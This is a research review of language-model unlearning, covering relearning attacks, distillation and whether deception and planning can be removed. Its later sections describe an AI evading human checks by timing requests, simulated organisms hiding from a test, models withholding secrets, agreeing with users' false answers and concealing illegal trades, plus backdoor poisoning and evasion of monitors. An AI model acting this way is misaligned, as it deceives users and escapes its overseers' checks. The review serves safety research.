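Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by whether it is catastrophic and whether it is reversible. It is catastrophic if performance collapses on the retain set as well as the forget set, and reversible if brief further training restores performance on the forget set. Clean removal would be neither catastrophic nor reversible.

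Xu and colleagues also measured how much unlearning changed the model's activations. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. At each layer, they recorded how far the leading direction rotated and how far the activations moved within the plane of the top two directions. The mean PCA distance is that movement averaged over all layers. They also measured whether the model still represents the same texts as similar (centred kernel alignment) and how sensitive its outputs are to each weight (Fisher information).

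Many of the tests used Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. After a single removal request, further training restored most of the lost accuracy for each of six unlearning methods. The table shows the results of 100 successive requests with gradient ascent. Each cell gives the value after unlearning, then the value after further training on the forget set. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

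| Learning rate | Forget set (%) | Retain set (%) | Mean PCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 133.2 → 104.6 |

At the two lower rates, the model seemed ruined, but both scores recovered. At the highest rate, neither recovered, so the removal lasted but left the model useless. This difference is hard to predict from accuracy after unlearning, since 9.1% and 0.0% both look like total failure, whereas the PCA distances differ more than tenfold.

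Xu and colleagues came closest to clean removal with a method that changes only the most influential weights. In one test, accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8%, and further training raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14.1 points, and that training used only unrelated text. In their main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

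### Recovery or re-teaching?

At the lower learning rates, further training raised accuracy on the forget set slightly above its original level. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning and then relearning may improve a model's representations. A simpler explanation is that training on the forget set taught the model some of the material again.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tests have this problem. The researchers trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU collection of invented authors existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of those authors. Its accuracy then improved on questions about others in the collection. Phi-1.5 had no old knowledge of them to recover, so a similar improvement in an unlearned model doesn't prove that the model had kept the answers.

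The scoring method can also affect whether removed knowledge appears to return. Feng and colleagues tested unlearned models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology after further training. The models regained roughly their original accuracy when scoring used the probabilities of the letters A to D. They did not show the same recovery when scoring used the probabilities of the full answers, especially with one of the two unlearning methods. Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little information as possible and cover the different ways people will use the model.

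This objection is serious when researchers report only how much accuracy rises. It matters less if they also give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge, as Lee and colleagues did, because any re-teaching should help both models.

Another solution is to use facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the random birthdays in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Gradient ascent lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on these birthdays from 99.3% to 23.5%, about the same as guessing. After training on some of the birthdays, the model got 87.2% of the others right. The training could not have supplied those dates, so the model must have kept them. Random birthdays also have almost no connections to other facts, so a fact can return even when there are no related facts to reconstruct it from.

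### Where the knowledge remains

Guo and colleagues attribute such recoveries to "cover layers", the few layers that unlearning changes enough to block the answer. They argue that little of the training signal then reaches the layers that still hold the knowledge. Their method, KUnBR, identifies the layers where the forget set produces the largest gradients, which they call knowledge density. After a first round of unlearning, KUnBR moves a block of high-density layers into a copy of the original model, where nothing blocks the answer, and unlearns again while changing only that block. It then puts the block back and repeats this with the next one.

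They tested the unlearned models by training them on one part of the forget set and asking about the rest. After KUnBR, Llama 3 8B answered 38.8% of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, compared with 52.2% to 66.8% after five other methods. Without the step that moves blocks, it answered 62.4% correctly. KUnBR's advantage was less consistent on Zephyr 7B, which answered slightly fewer birthday questions correctly after gradient difference, a standard method, than after KUnBR (46.5% against 47.1%).

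The evidence that density is the right guide is weaker. On questions about the dates of historical events, accuracy after further training ranged from 15.2% to 50.0%, with no clear pattern, as Guo and colleagues varied how many blocks they divided the model into and how many they selected. Density also doesn't measure centrality, because it reflects how sensitive the model's answers about the forget set are to a layer's weights, whether or not other knowledge uses those weights.

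In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied directions in the activations rather than layers, using PCA on the MLP activations that Llama 3.1 8B produced for the forget set. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along the dominant directions. Further training often reversed more than 90% of that change, but it reversed less of the change along minor directions.

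Their theory gives an approximate formula for this:

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, T is the number of further training steps, and c is a constant. If training reverses 90% of the change along one direction, the formula predicts that it will reverse about 21% along a direction with a tenth of the variance. The derivation assumes that the model is approximately linear and that the new training text has the same dominant directions as the forgotten text.

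Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method, MCU, that leaves the dominant directions out when calculating the unlearning loss. The original model answered 57.6% of questions about hazardous cybersecurity correctly. After unlearning with a standard method and then further training, it answered 55.8% correctly. Adding MCU lowered this only a little, to 52.0%. Adding CIR instead, Sondej and Yang's method for removing common directions from each update, lowered it to 37.2%, and adding both lowered it to 31.6%. When Xiao and colleagues used both but replaced the 32 dominant directions in MCU with 32 middling or random ones, accuracy rose to about 37%, so the choice of directions matters.

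Avoiding common directions seems to make removal more durable as well as more specific. If central concepts lie mostly along dominant directions, they should return more easily than peripheral ones. But Xiao and colleagues identified directions that are common within the forget set, which may differ from those the rest of the model uses most.

### Training a fresh model

If hidden knowledge survives in a model's weights, a developer can use distillation to train a new model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of the old one, the teacher. Lee and colleagues did this with unlearned models as teachers and students that began with random weights. The students learned the behaviour that the teachers still showed. When trained on the removed skill, they learned it much more slowly than the teachers relearned it, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never learned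 it.

The drawback is that the developer has to train a whole model again. Lee and colleagues also propose a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Distillation then repairs the damage, using the undamaged unlearned model as the teacher. Increasing α makes the removal more durable, but the repair takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation. It required labels for only 0.01% of the training data. In a more realistic test on Gemma 2 2B, with milder damage and a much shorter repair, MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average.

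The result also depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, distillation helped less when the teacher was a model unlearned with RMU. Compared with the best teacher, this model had lost more of its addition and subtraction and kept more of its multiplication and division.

Distillation probably can't remove a concept if the behaviour we want to keep depends on it. A student trained to reproduce good answers to physics problems would have to learn multiplication, even if its teacher never multiplied when asked to. The skills Lee and colleagues targeted don't pose this problem, since a model can write English without knowing Korean and add without knowing how to multiply. Their results may therefore not hold for more central skills.

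### Do central facts return faster?

Centrality could affect how removed knowledge returns in two opposite ways. Later training on a central fact's neighbours might help rebuild it, so it returns faster than a peripheral fact. Or removing a central fact might disrupt many shared weights, leaving less to rebuild it from.

The best evidence that later training can rebuild removed knowledge comes from knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models and represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers. In one version, TransE, the fact that Paris is the capital of France counts as true if the numbers for Paris plus those for "capital of" come close to those for France. An unlearning method can remove this fact by changing the numbers for Paris and France, but that also disturbs other facts about them. When later training repairs those other facts, it moves the numbers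 back, and the removed fact returns.

Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, found that forgotten facts can return when an unlearned model is trained on other true facts. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model retrained without the forgotten facts, which recovered some of them by inference from the rest of the graph. In one test with TransE, a model unlearned with an existing method recovered more than the retrained model did. The difference was 76% of the knowledge that retraining had removed. This figure comes from the training set-up, out of 48, that brought back the most.

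Their theory also suggests that centrality affects how much of an edit survives later training. In a simplified form, the share that survives along a given direction is σ/(λ + σ), where σ is larger when the later training is shorter and λ measures how strongly that direction affects the facts in the training data. If σ is 1, half the edit survives when λ is 1, but a tenth survives when λ is 9. Training on more facts about an entity can raise λ but never lower it, so later training should reverse more of an edit to a well-connected entity. The main results average over all forgotten facts, so they don't test this prediction.

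The effect may be weaker in language models, which have no separate list of numbers for Paris. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten fictional authors from the TOFU dataset, then asked for their names given details such as a date and place of birth. Further training on other facts about the same authors restored fewer names than training on similarly worded questions about different authors. In one test with gradient ascent, training on the other facts restored no names, while training on the similarly worded questions restored them within a few steps.

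Yoon and colleagues also re-examined a benchmark that had found more recovery after training on related topics. Most of the difference disappeared when they trained on every text for the same number of steps and compared the highest recovery reached. For Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry himself.

These results suggest that further training often restores a hidden answer without relying on related facts. But the TOFU test had little chance of showing an effect from related facts, because an author's name can't be inferred from their occupation. The test also required recalling the name from the details, the reverse of the related questions. Related facts may matter more when the hidden answer follows logically from them, as with family relationships.

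*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) provides some indirect support for a faster return. It measured how quickly models learned the identifiers of medical terms. Models learned an identifier about 2.7 times as fast if they already had some latent knowledge of it, and two of three popularity measures also predicted faster learning. However, popularity differs from connectedness, and these models were learning the facts rather than relearning them after removal.

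The main evidence for deeper removal is that well-connected facts survive gradient ascent less often, which Shah and colleagues attribute to damaged shared weights. But they tested what models could answer immediately after unlearning, not what returned with more training. Xu and colleagues found that severe disruption can make a loss permanent, although in their experiment it also destroyed the knowledge they wanted to keep.

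As with unlearning itself, which prediction holds may depend on whether the developer preserves the fact's neighbours, because training that preserves them may also repair what they share with the fact.

A brief literature search found no study that compares how quickly central and peripheral facts return after being removed from a language model. Such a study would also need to give the same further training to a model that had never learned the facts. Central facts are probably easier to infer from other knowledge, so without this comparison, researchers could mistake a new inference for knowledge the model had kept.

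## Why might deception and planning resist removal?

Most experiments so far have removed facts, topics or fairly separate skills such as Korean and multiplication. Experimenters could collect examples of each to use as a forget set. Deception may be different. Since 2023, some AI safety researchers have argued that a capable model need not contain any particular thing whose removal would stop it from deceiving people.

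### Deception without deceptive thoughts

Their argument runs as follows:

- Whether deceiving someone would help a system reach its goal is a fact about the world, not a property of the system's thoughts. If an inspection would delay a project, misleading the inspector would speed it up, even if the system has never considered doing so.
- A system that is good at solving problems in general is good at finding and using helpful facts of every kind.
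- Training can block reasoning that is recognisably about deception, but it has to leave the general problem-solving methods in place because the system needs them for ordinary work.
- Those methods can therefore lead to actions that deceive people, through steps that nobody would label deceptive.

A thought experiment shows how this might happen. An AI designs experiments for a biology laboratory, and training has given it internal blocks that stop any reasoning about how to mislead the staff. The AI finds that long lists of instructions lead to long delays. The delays occur because people are checking the lists, but reasoning about those checks is close to reasoning about deception, so the blocks stop it. Another part of the AI treats the interruption as an ordinary fault. It rewrites the problem as an abstract graph, a form the AI also uses for strategy games and network routing, and searches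 for a solution. The solution is to send about a dozen short requests, then the long one on a particular weekday. This plan gets around the checks, although no step in the reasoning was about deceiving anyone.

The developers could extend the blocks to cover graph searches, but this might make the AI worse at strategy games and routing. Blocking the general method would prevent more deception than blocking only explicit thoughts about it, but it would also affect more of the AI's other abilities. *Truth and Advantage* makes the same point with an AI whose developers try to keep it from learning that the Earth is round. Giving it false texts might work while it knows little. A more capable AI could work out the Earth's shape by comparing shadows in two cities, and its developers couldn't train it not to use trigonometry without ruining its other abilities.

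Deception can even arise without reasoning, in which case there are no deceptive thoughts to find. Around 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He measured each mutant in a test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to pause their replication during the test and resume it afterwards. When he made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up at random, so that some passed by luck.

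The laboratory story is fanciful, as its defenders admit, and shows only that such a failure is possible. The failure occurs only if the AI's problem-solving carries over to the abstract graph but its ability to recognise deception does not. If both carried over equally well, the blocks would stop the plan. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that learn general methods quickly but learn what counts as deception only from a limited set of examples.

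### A capacity assembled from other skills

If the argument is right, deception is central in a way that the usual measures don't capture. Link counts, activation overlap and ablation counts all start with an identifiable fact or feature and measure its connections. Deception may instead be only a combination of skills, each with other uses.

Barez and colleagues similarly argue that dangerous capabilities can emerge from combinations of harmless knowledge. A model that has unlearned how to exploit a security flaw might reconstruct the method from basic programming concepts. They expect removal to get harder as it becomes less clear which training data is responsible. In their ordering, a single training example is the easiest to remove, followed by general knowledge drawn from many examples, then knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts. Capabilities that combine several basic skills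 are the hardest.

In the online discussion of the distillation experiments by Lee and colleagues, a reader suggested adding noise mainly to the weights that contribute most to the unwanted behaviour, instead of damaging the whole model. A reply, apparently from a co-author, said this would depend on the target's breadth (how wide-ranging the capability is in human terms) and its spread (how widely the model distributes it across the weights). Either might make a target hard to remove. Broad capabilities tend to be more spread out, but the two can differ.

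Recalling a fact is narrow and often localised, so it should be a good target for this approach. According to the reply, deception is probably high in both breadth and spread, because a model may have to work out what is true, what else would be plausible, what other people believe and how to word an output to manipulate those beliefs. Beyond some threshold of breadth and spread, removal may become effectively impossible. These are predictions, and the reply includes no measurements of either property for deception.

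The reply uses "entangledness" to describe a skill that is spread across many weights, but such a skill may not share those weights with anything else. The reply also discusses sharing, and suggests that a model may build many harmful capabilities from the same features as benign ones, with some additions.

A capacity that depends on several skills can also fail when any one of them fails. Suppose that a convincing lie needs all four of the skills in the reply, and that each works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The lie then succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If a developer weakens each skill to 80%, the lie succeeds about 41% of the time, a relative drop of 38%. The success rate of a task that needs only one of the skills would drop by 11%. Mild damage to every skill would therefore harm deception more than it harms simpler abilities.

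Some valuable tasks need the same combination of skills. A good teacher has to know the right answer, think of plausible mistakes, work out what the student believes and choose words that will change that belief. Teaching differs from lying mostly in its purpose, which this kind of damage doesn't affect. If teaching uses the same four skills, it loses the same 38%.

### Trees in children's stories

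Lee and colleagues also describe a small experiment on a skill that was hard to isolate. They took a model that wrote simple stories, made it forget how to write stories involving trees, and then trained a new model to reproduce its outputs. The new model was still vulnerable to retraining on the removed skill. They say this would not have happened if they had instead removed the tree stories from the training data.

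In a related preliminary test, the team left the forget data out of the text used for distillation, but the new model still performed well on the forget data. Leaving it out did work when the forget and retain data were in different languages. One team member suggested that the difference depends on how similar the contexts are. For example, when a story reaches "the bird sat in the", a model that has learned about trees will give "tree" a high probability even if the next word is "nest". A new model trained to match those probabilities can learn about trees from a story that doesn't mention them.

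Honest and dishonest persuasion also occur in similar contexts, so deception may be more like trees than like a foreign language in how cleanly it can be removed. But the experiment is only suggestive, because it didn't compare trees with a less central element of the stories.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an essay by one of the team, argues more broadly that training produces weights that are useful for prediction and support many behaviours at once. On this view, what people see as a capability or tendency is a consequence of the whole learned structure, not a separate module. The work needed to remove it robustly would then be proportional to how much of that structure has to change. Its writer suspects that no robust method will take little work, at least until the largest models are sparse and fully interpretable.

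This claim goes well beyond the experiments with languages and arithmetic, and the essay presents it largely as intuition. If it is right, even peripheral knowledge would be hard to remove robustly. Centrality would still matter, because removing a concept that relies on more of the structure would do more damage to the rest of the model.

### Removing something that deception needs

A developer could instead remove knowledge that a model would need to deceive people successfully. Lee and colleagues suggest targets such as data-centre security practices, the methods developers use to control AI systems, and the fact that the model is an AI. Barez and colleagues suggest using unlearning to change what a model knows about its own situation, such as how its developers train and test it. Most of these targets are ordinary facts and topics, so they are much easier to define than deception.

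A capable model might work out the knowledge that was removed. Lee and colleagues reply that some details, such as the exact security measures at a particular data centre, are hard to deduce. They also expect a period in which models are dangerous enough to justify unlearning but not yet capable enough to reconstruct the removed knowledge. Even a model that could do so might need longer and more explicit reasoning, which people could monitor.

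A reader of their work worried that stopping such reasoning whenever a monitor detects it would favour attempts that go undetected. The reply was that this should not affect the model unless the developer also trains on the monitor's verdicts. That seems right about the model's weights, but a system that makes many attempts could still get past the monitor by luck.

Removing these ingredients also has drawbacks. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may be unable to recognise and avoid them, so the removal could weaken the model's own safeguards. Removing a model's knowledge that it is an AI, in order to prevent deception, would make it give false answers about itself.

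### Does planning have features of its own?

The argument about deception also applies to planning. An AI agent that books travel or fixes software has to choose a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and a harmful plan may use the same methods to reach a different goal. To remove only harmful planning, a developer would need to find something in the model that distinguishes it from useful planning. Even finding planning in general has been difficult.

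Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning that a model does without writing out a plan. To count as evidence of planning, a representation of a future word had to cause the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant".

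They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They identified the features involved using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce the computation of an MLP block. Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Before it chose the article, its features for "accountant" were active, and these activated features that promoted "an".

Ablating the features for the planned word made the models less likely to choose "an" in cases they had got right. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely in cases they had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", the more common article, which the models tended to choose anyway. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not improve the answers, so the effect was specific to the planned-word features.

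However, the features seemed to represent the planned word and were not specific to planning. Ablating the "accountant" features would disrupt this plan and probably other text about accountants, but the model could still plan for "engineer". To stop this kind of planning altogether, a developer would have to ablate features for a large part of the vocabulary or break the links between those features and the earlier words.

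Breaking the links may also damage other abilities. Strengthening the planned-word features had a much weaker effect when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed. The plan therefore worked partly through features for saying "a" or "an", which ordinary grammar presumably requires. This is consistent with planning being built from other parts, though the plan here extends only a word or two ahead.

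There is less evidence about longer plans. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for "rabbit" could be active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before the model wrote a line of verse ending in that word, and that changing the feature also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of the line around it. Agents often write out their plans, so removing an internal form of planning might leave the written form intact.

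At least one ingredient of planning seems easy to locate. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) studied language models fine-tuned to solve planning problems. A linear classifier could predict from their activations whether an action was valid, and its accuracy levelled off around the middle layers. In principle, a developer could erase that information. But a classifier can detect information that the model never uses. Knowing which actions are possible is also useful beyond planning, so erasing that knowledge could make a model worse at other tasks, such as explaining a recipe.

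*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) analyses language models' test results instead of their activations. The study used ACPBench Hard, a benchmark with eight kinds of task that cover individual actions, the states they lead to and whole plans. It fitted statistical models that infer underlying abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers, as educational researchers do with exam results. Two distinct abilities explained the patterns better than a single general one. If planning does depend on two abilities, a developer who removed one might leave much of a model's planning intact. The result does not show whether the two abilities use different weights, which would determine whether a developer could remove them separately.

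### Changing the motive instead

Even if the ability to deceive is too widely shared to remove, a developer might still be able to remove the tendency. Critics of the original argument point out that the AI in the laboratory story pursues its goal intelligently, while its honesty consists only of blocks on certain thoughts. If honesty were also one of its goals, it would apply its general problem-solving to that goal too. It could look for ways a plan might mislead the staff and then change the plan, even if it had found the plan in a very abstract form.

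Defenders of the argument doubt that training would give an AI the goal of avoiding deception. Designing a successful experiment is a fairly definite aim, whereas avoiding deception means avoiding a huge range of behaviours with unclear boundaries. They expect punishment for deceptive thoughts to produce more blocks on those thoughts, which a reflective AI might come to treat as obstacles to its real goal. One critic answered that models learned to write poetry despite its unclear boundaries. But misjudging what counts as deception may do harm, unlike misjudging what counts as a poem.

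The critics also dispute that one goal must eventually displace the other. Suppose an agent tries to maximise log(A) + log(B), where A is progress on its task and B is its honesty. If A and B each equal the effort spent on them, and total effort is fixed, the agent does best by dividing its effort equally. It would never give up honesty entirely, because log(B) falls without limit as B approaches zero. This example shows that an agent can keep two competing goals, but not that training would produce such an agent. The critics concede that punishing an AI for deception may teach it only to avoid being caught.

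Both sides of this debate hold that a system's tendency to deceive depends on its goals. Removing that tendency would therefore mean changing those goals, or changing the system's circumstances so that deception no longer helps, though the system could still be able to deceive. This is different from removing a concept, and the number of other skills that use the same ability may be a poor predictor of how hard it is.

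Some evidence suggests that tendencies can be hard to remove even when their source is known. An attacker can "poison" a model by adding training examples that make it misbehave, for instance whenever a certain phrase appears. The poisoned examples form an exact forget set, which deception lacks. In *Position*, Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the resulting behaviour, across several kinds of attack and model. They call such effects "derived capabilities", because what the model learned extends beyond the examples. A planted behaviour may differ from one that follows from a model's goals, so these failures don't show whether a tendency to deceive would be equally persistent.

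Distillation might also remove a tendency. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* speculates that if a model behaves well only to conceal a harmful goal, a new model trained on its outputs might learn the good behaviour without the goal. In the discussion of the original experiments by Lee and colleagues, one of the researchers was more cautious, saying that visible good behaviour would probably carry over to the new model, but that it was less clear what would happen to a hidden goal or whether one might emerge during later training. If that training rewards success on tasks where deception helps, it could produce the tendency again.

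## What happened when researchers suppressed deception and refusal?

Researchers have tried to remove deception from language models in only a few experiments, using different definitions of deception. All of the experiments tested whether the behaviour stopped, but only some measured what else changed.

### Repeated ablation in a small model

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, set out to test whether deception is a separate part that one can cut out. The experiment used DistilGPT-2, a model with only 82 million parameters, and defined deception as deliberately giving a false answer to a prompt that asks for one. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones. Kapelko used sparse autoencoders to find features in two of the model's MLP layers, then gave each feature a score:

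deception score = (highest activation on false statements) / (average activation on true statements)

In each of ten cycles, Kapelko ablated up to 50 of the highest-scoring features and then trained the model on the false statements alone. The deception score fell sharply after each ablation but recovered during training, often to a higher level than before. Over the ten cycles, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed across the model and deeply entangled with its general language ability.

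The evidence for this is weak. Training on false statements would teach almost any model to produce them, so the recovery doesn't show that the model had kept anything. Most of the rise in perplexity also came during this training. A small model trained only on false statements may get worse at predicting Wikipedia even without any ablation. The ablations themselves had little chance to do harm, because Kapelko limited the number of features ablated in each cycle to keep the rise in perplexity below a threshold.

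Two controls would help, one running the same training without any ablation and the other running the same cycles with randomly chosen features. Kapelko acknowledges that the second is missing.

The score is also a poor guide to which features matter, because it divides a maximum by an average. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one in every hundred statements, regardless of whether they are true, and zero on the rest. Its score is 10/0.1 = 100, although it has nothing to do with deception.

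### The best-connected features for keeping a secret

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) ranked deception features by their connections. They define deception as withholding available information because of an explicit instruction. Qwen3-4B's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) contained a random string and an instruction to keep it hidden. A user then asked for the string, and the researchers counted the response as deceptive if the model withheld it.

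Starting from words such as "hidden" and "private", the researchers traced by hand which features influenced the answer. They found 112 and selected the ten that appeared most often across 100 prompts. To suppress a feature, they subtracted five times its activation. By their formula, this turns an activation of x into −4x, which reverses the feature instead of just switching it off.

Suppressing all ten features made the model reveal the secret in every case where it had concealed it. Amplifying them made the model conceal the secret in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the secret in 50% of the cases where it had concealed it. Some of the effect of such large changes may therefore come from general disruption.

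Lim and colleagues then counted how many of the ten features each one feeds into. "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" each feed into six, while the other eight average 0.5. Suppressing these two together ended concealment in 100% of cases, compared with an average of 45.8% for the 28 possible pairs of the other eight. By this measure, centrality predicted how much control a feature gave over the behaviour.

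Two other differences might explain the result. The two central features appeared in 95 and 86 of the 100 prompts, while some of the others appeared in fewer than 60, and subtracting a multiple of a feature's activation does nothing when the feature is inactive. Layer position may also matter, because "Secrets/confidentiality" is in layer 8, while seven of the eight comparison features are in layer 23 or later and have fewer layers left to influence.

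This count also measures how central a feature is within a group of related features, not how widely the rest of the model uses it. Lim and colleagues did not test the model's general abilities, so the experiment can't show whether suppressing central features harms those abilities more than suppressing less central ones. Features for confidentiality presumably have legitimate uses, such as protecting a customer's password.

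### Side effects of steering

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found that suppressing deception features changes answers that don't obviously involve deception. They chose features of Llama 3.3 70B whose labels mention deception or roleplay, such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods", rather than defining deception by behaviour.

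The researchers asked the model to focus on its own act of focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. In each trial, they suppressed or amplified two to four of the features together. The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials with suppression and 16% with amplification. They also applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with suppression and 0.20 with amplification.

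Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may control honesty in general, in which case the model might be roleplaying when it *denies* being conscious. Suppression may instead weaken the effects of the training that teaches models to deny consciousness. But they report that the same steering had little effect on violent, sexual and other content that such training discourages, though they don't rule out a partial effect. The model may also be imitating human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay.

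The TruthfulQA result also has a simpler explanation. It compares suppression with amplification, so the gap could arise because amplification makes answers worse, even if suppression doesn't improve them. These findings don't show whether the model is conscious, but they suggest that a developer who suppresses features labelled "deception" should expect changes in other behaviour.

How much steering harms general ability depends partly on the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered the same Llama model towards honesty with two methods. One kept its MMLU score within about 3 points of the original, while the other lowered it by 16 points. The second method intervenes whenever a token's activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary between honest and dishonest text, so it unnecessarily changed many neutral tokens.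 Damage from steering is therefore weak evidence that honesty is entangled with knowledge, unless other methods also cause it.

Testing features one at a time can also miss damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied three features at nearly right angles. Suppressing any one of them did not harm performance on unrelated tasks, but suppressing all three reduced the model's answers to placeholder text. Random directions that changed the activations by the same amount did not have this effect. The features were not specifically about deception, but the result shows why experiments that suppress several deception features at once should test unrelated tasks and include random controls.

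### Unlearning deception in larger models

The most thorough removal experiment is in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, September 2026). Tang and Khanna tested two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They call a statement deceptive when the model making it does not hold it to be true.

The researchers asked each model the same questions with and without pressure to deceive. The pressure usually came from a system prompt telling the model to please the user by agreeing, and a user who suggested a wrong answer. The forget set contained questions that the model answered correctly without pressure and falsely under it. For example, the DeepSeek model correctly named Darwin as the Australian town bombed in February 1942 when there was no pressure, but under pressure it agreed with a user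 who suggested Sydney. The researchers wanted to remove the link between the pressure and the false answer while keeping the fact about Darwin.

The table compares three of the methods the researchers used. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a restrained form of gradient ascent, makes the deceptive answers less likely without specifying what the model should say instead. Counterfactual distillation trains the model to respond under pressure with the reasoning and answer it gave without pressure. PACT, the researchers' own method, adds a short passage to that reasoning in which the model acknowledges the pressure and declines to follow it. PACT also trains on the original model's responses to harmless system prompts.

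| Model and method | Deceptive answers (%) | Secrets kept, out of 30 | System-prompt instructions followed (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, original | 66.6 | 27 | 94.2 | – |
| QwQ, NPO | 2.5 | 18 | 96.6 | +3.0 |
| QwQ, counterfactual distillation | 0.7 | 2 | 74.8 | +0.7 |
| QwQ, PACT | 1.0 | 28 | 93.6 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek, original | 50.4 | 28 | 82.4 | – |
| DeepSeek, NPO | 25.0 | 25 | 82.6 | +0.7 |
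| DeepSeek, counterfactual distillation | 2.5 | 2 | 54.8 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek, PACT | 2.5 | 25 | 81.4 | −0.3 |

Scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, changed by no more than four points with any of these methods. But counterfactual distillation did damage that didn't show in those scores. After it, both models failed almost every time a system prompt asked them to keep a secret, such as a surprise party. Sometimes they revealed the secret, but more often they dropped their assigned role, refused or lectured the user. QwQ's success rate at following the instruction "never use commas" fell from 100% to 20%. Tang and Khanna explain that the training examples had taught the models to reason as if the system prompt were not there.

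PACT repaired most of this damage without bringing the deception back. Its extra training included other secrets and instructions, though none of the test items, so practice explains part of the repair. Most of the harm therefore came from the suppression method and was not an unavoidable result of entanglement between deception and other abilities.

One loss remained after PACT. On questions the models could not answer by themselves, they agreed less often when the user suggested the *correct* answer. QwQ's rate of agreement fell from 82% to 30%, and the DeepSeek model's fell from 81% to 25%. This loss may be harder to avoid, because a model that can't answer a question can't tell a correct suggestion from an incorrect one.

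The removal was specific after PACT, but it wasn't durable. Tang and Khanna trained the unlearned models for ten steps on deceptive answers to questions collected for the forget set but not used in the unlearning. By an automatic count, deception rose from 2.9% to 71.8% in QwQ, about the same as its original rate of 71.1%, and from 6.8% to 77.7% in the DeepSeek model, well above its original 63.1%. When they trained the original models on ten deceptive answers, the models deceived on only 44% (QwQ) and 31% (DeepSeek) of the questions they had previously answered without deceiving. This suggests that the unlearned models had kept something of what they were trained to forget, as many models do after unlearning facts. However, the questions on which the original models had resisted pressure may also have been the ones where deception was hardest to induce.

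Measurements inside the models support the first explanation. After counterfactual distillation, a linear classifier could still detect from the activations whether the model was under pressure, with 93% to 99% accuracy. The models' early response to the pressure was much the same as before, and the main change was a shift in the opposite direction in late layers. A few training steps could cancel such a shift, but ordinary training did not. After 100 steps on honest answers to related questions, the deception rate was 2.2% in QwQ and 5.8% in the DeepSeek model.

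Removal also carried over unevenly to other kinds of deception. When prompts asked the models to play characters with a reason to lie, such as a company's spokesperson, counterfactual distillation reduced the rate of lying from 44% to 21% in QwQ and from 35% to 18% in the DeepSeek model. In a simulated trading job, most versions of the training reduced illegal trades, but none made the models less likely to conceal a trade they had made. Yet when Tang and Khanna trained QwQ on only 90 examples of pressure to misstate facts, most of which had it play a character, its rate of agreeing with users' wrong answers fell from 66.6% to 7.4%. Some forms of deception evidently share a mechanism that training can change, but concealing a trade may depend on something else.

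Tang and Khanna's results show that a developer can suppress one form of deception with little loss of general ability. They did not measure centrality or compare deception with a more isolated behaviour, so their results do not show whether deception is harder to remove because of its connections.

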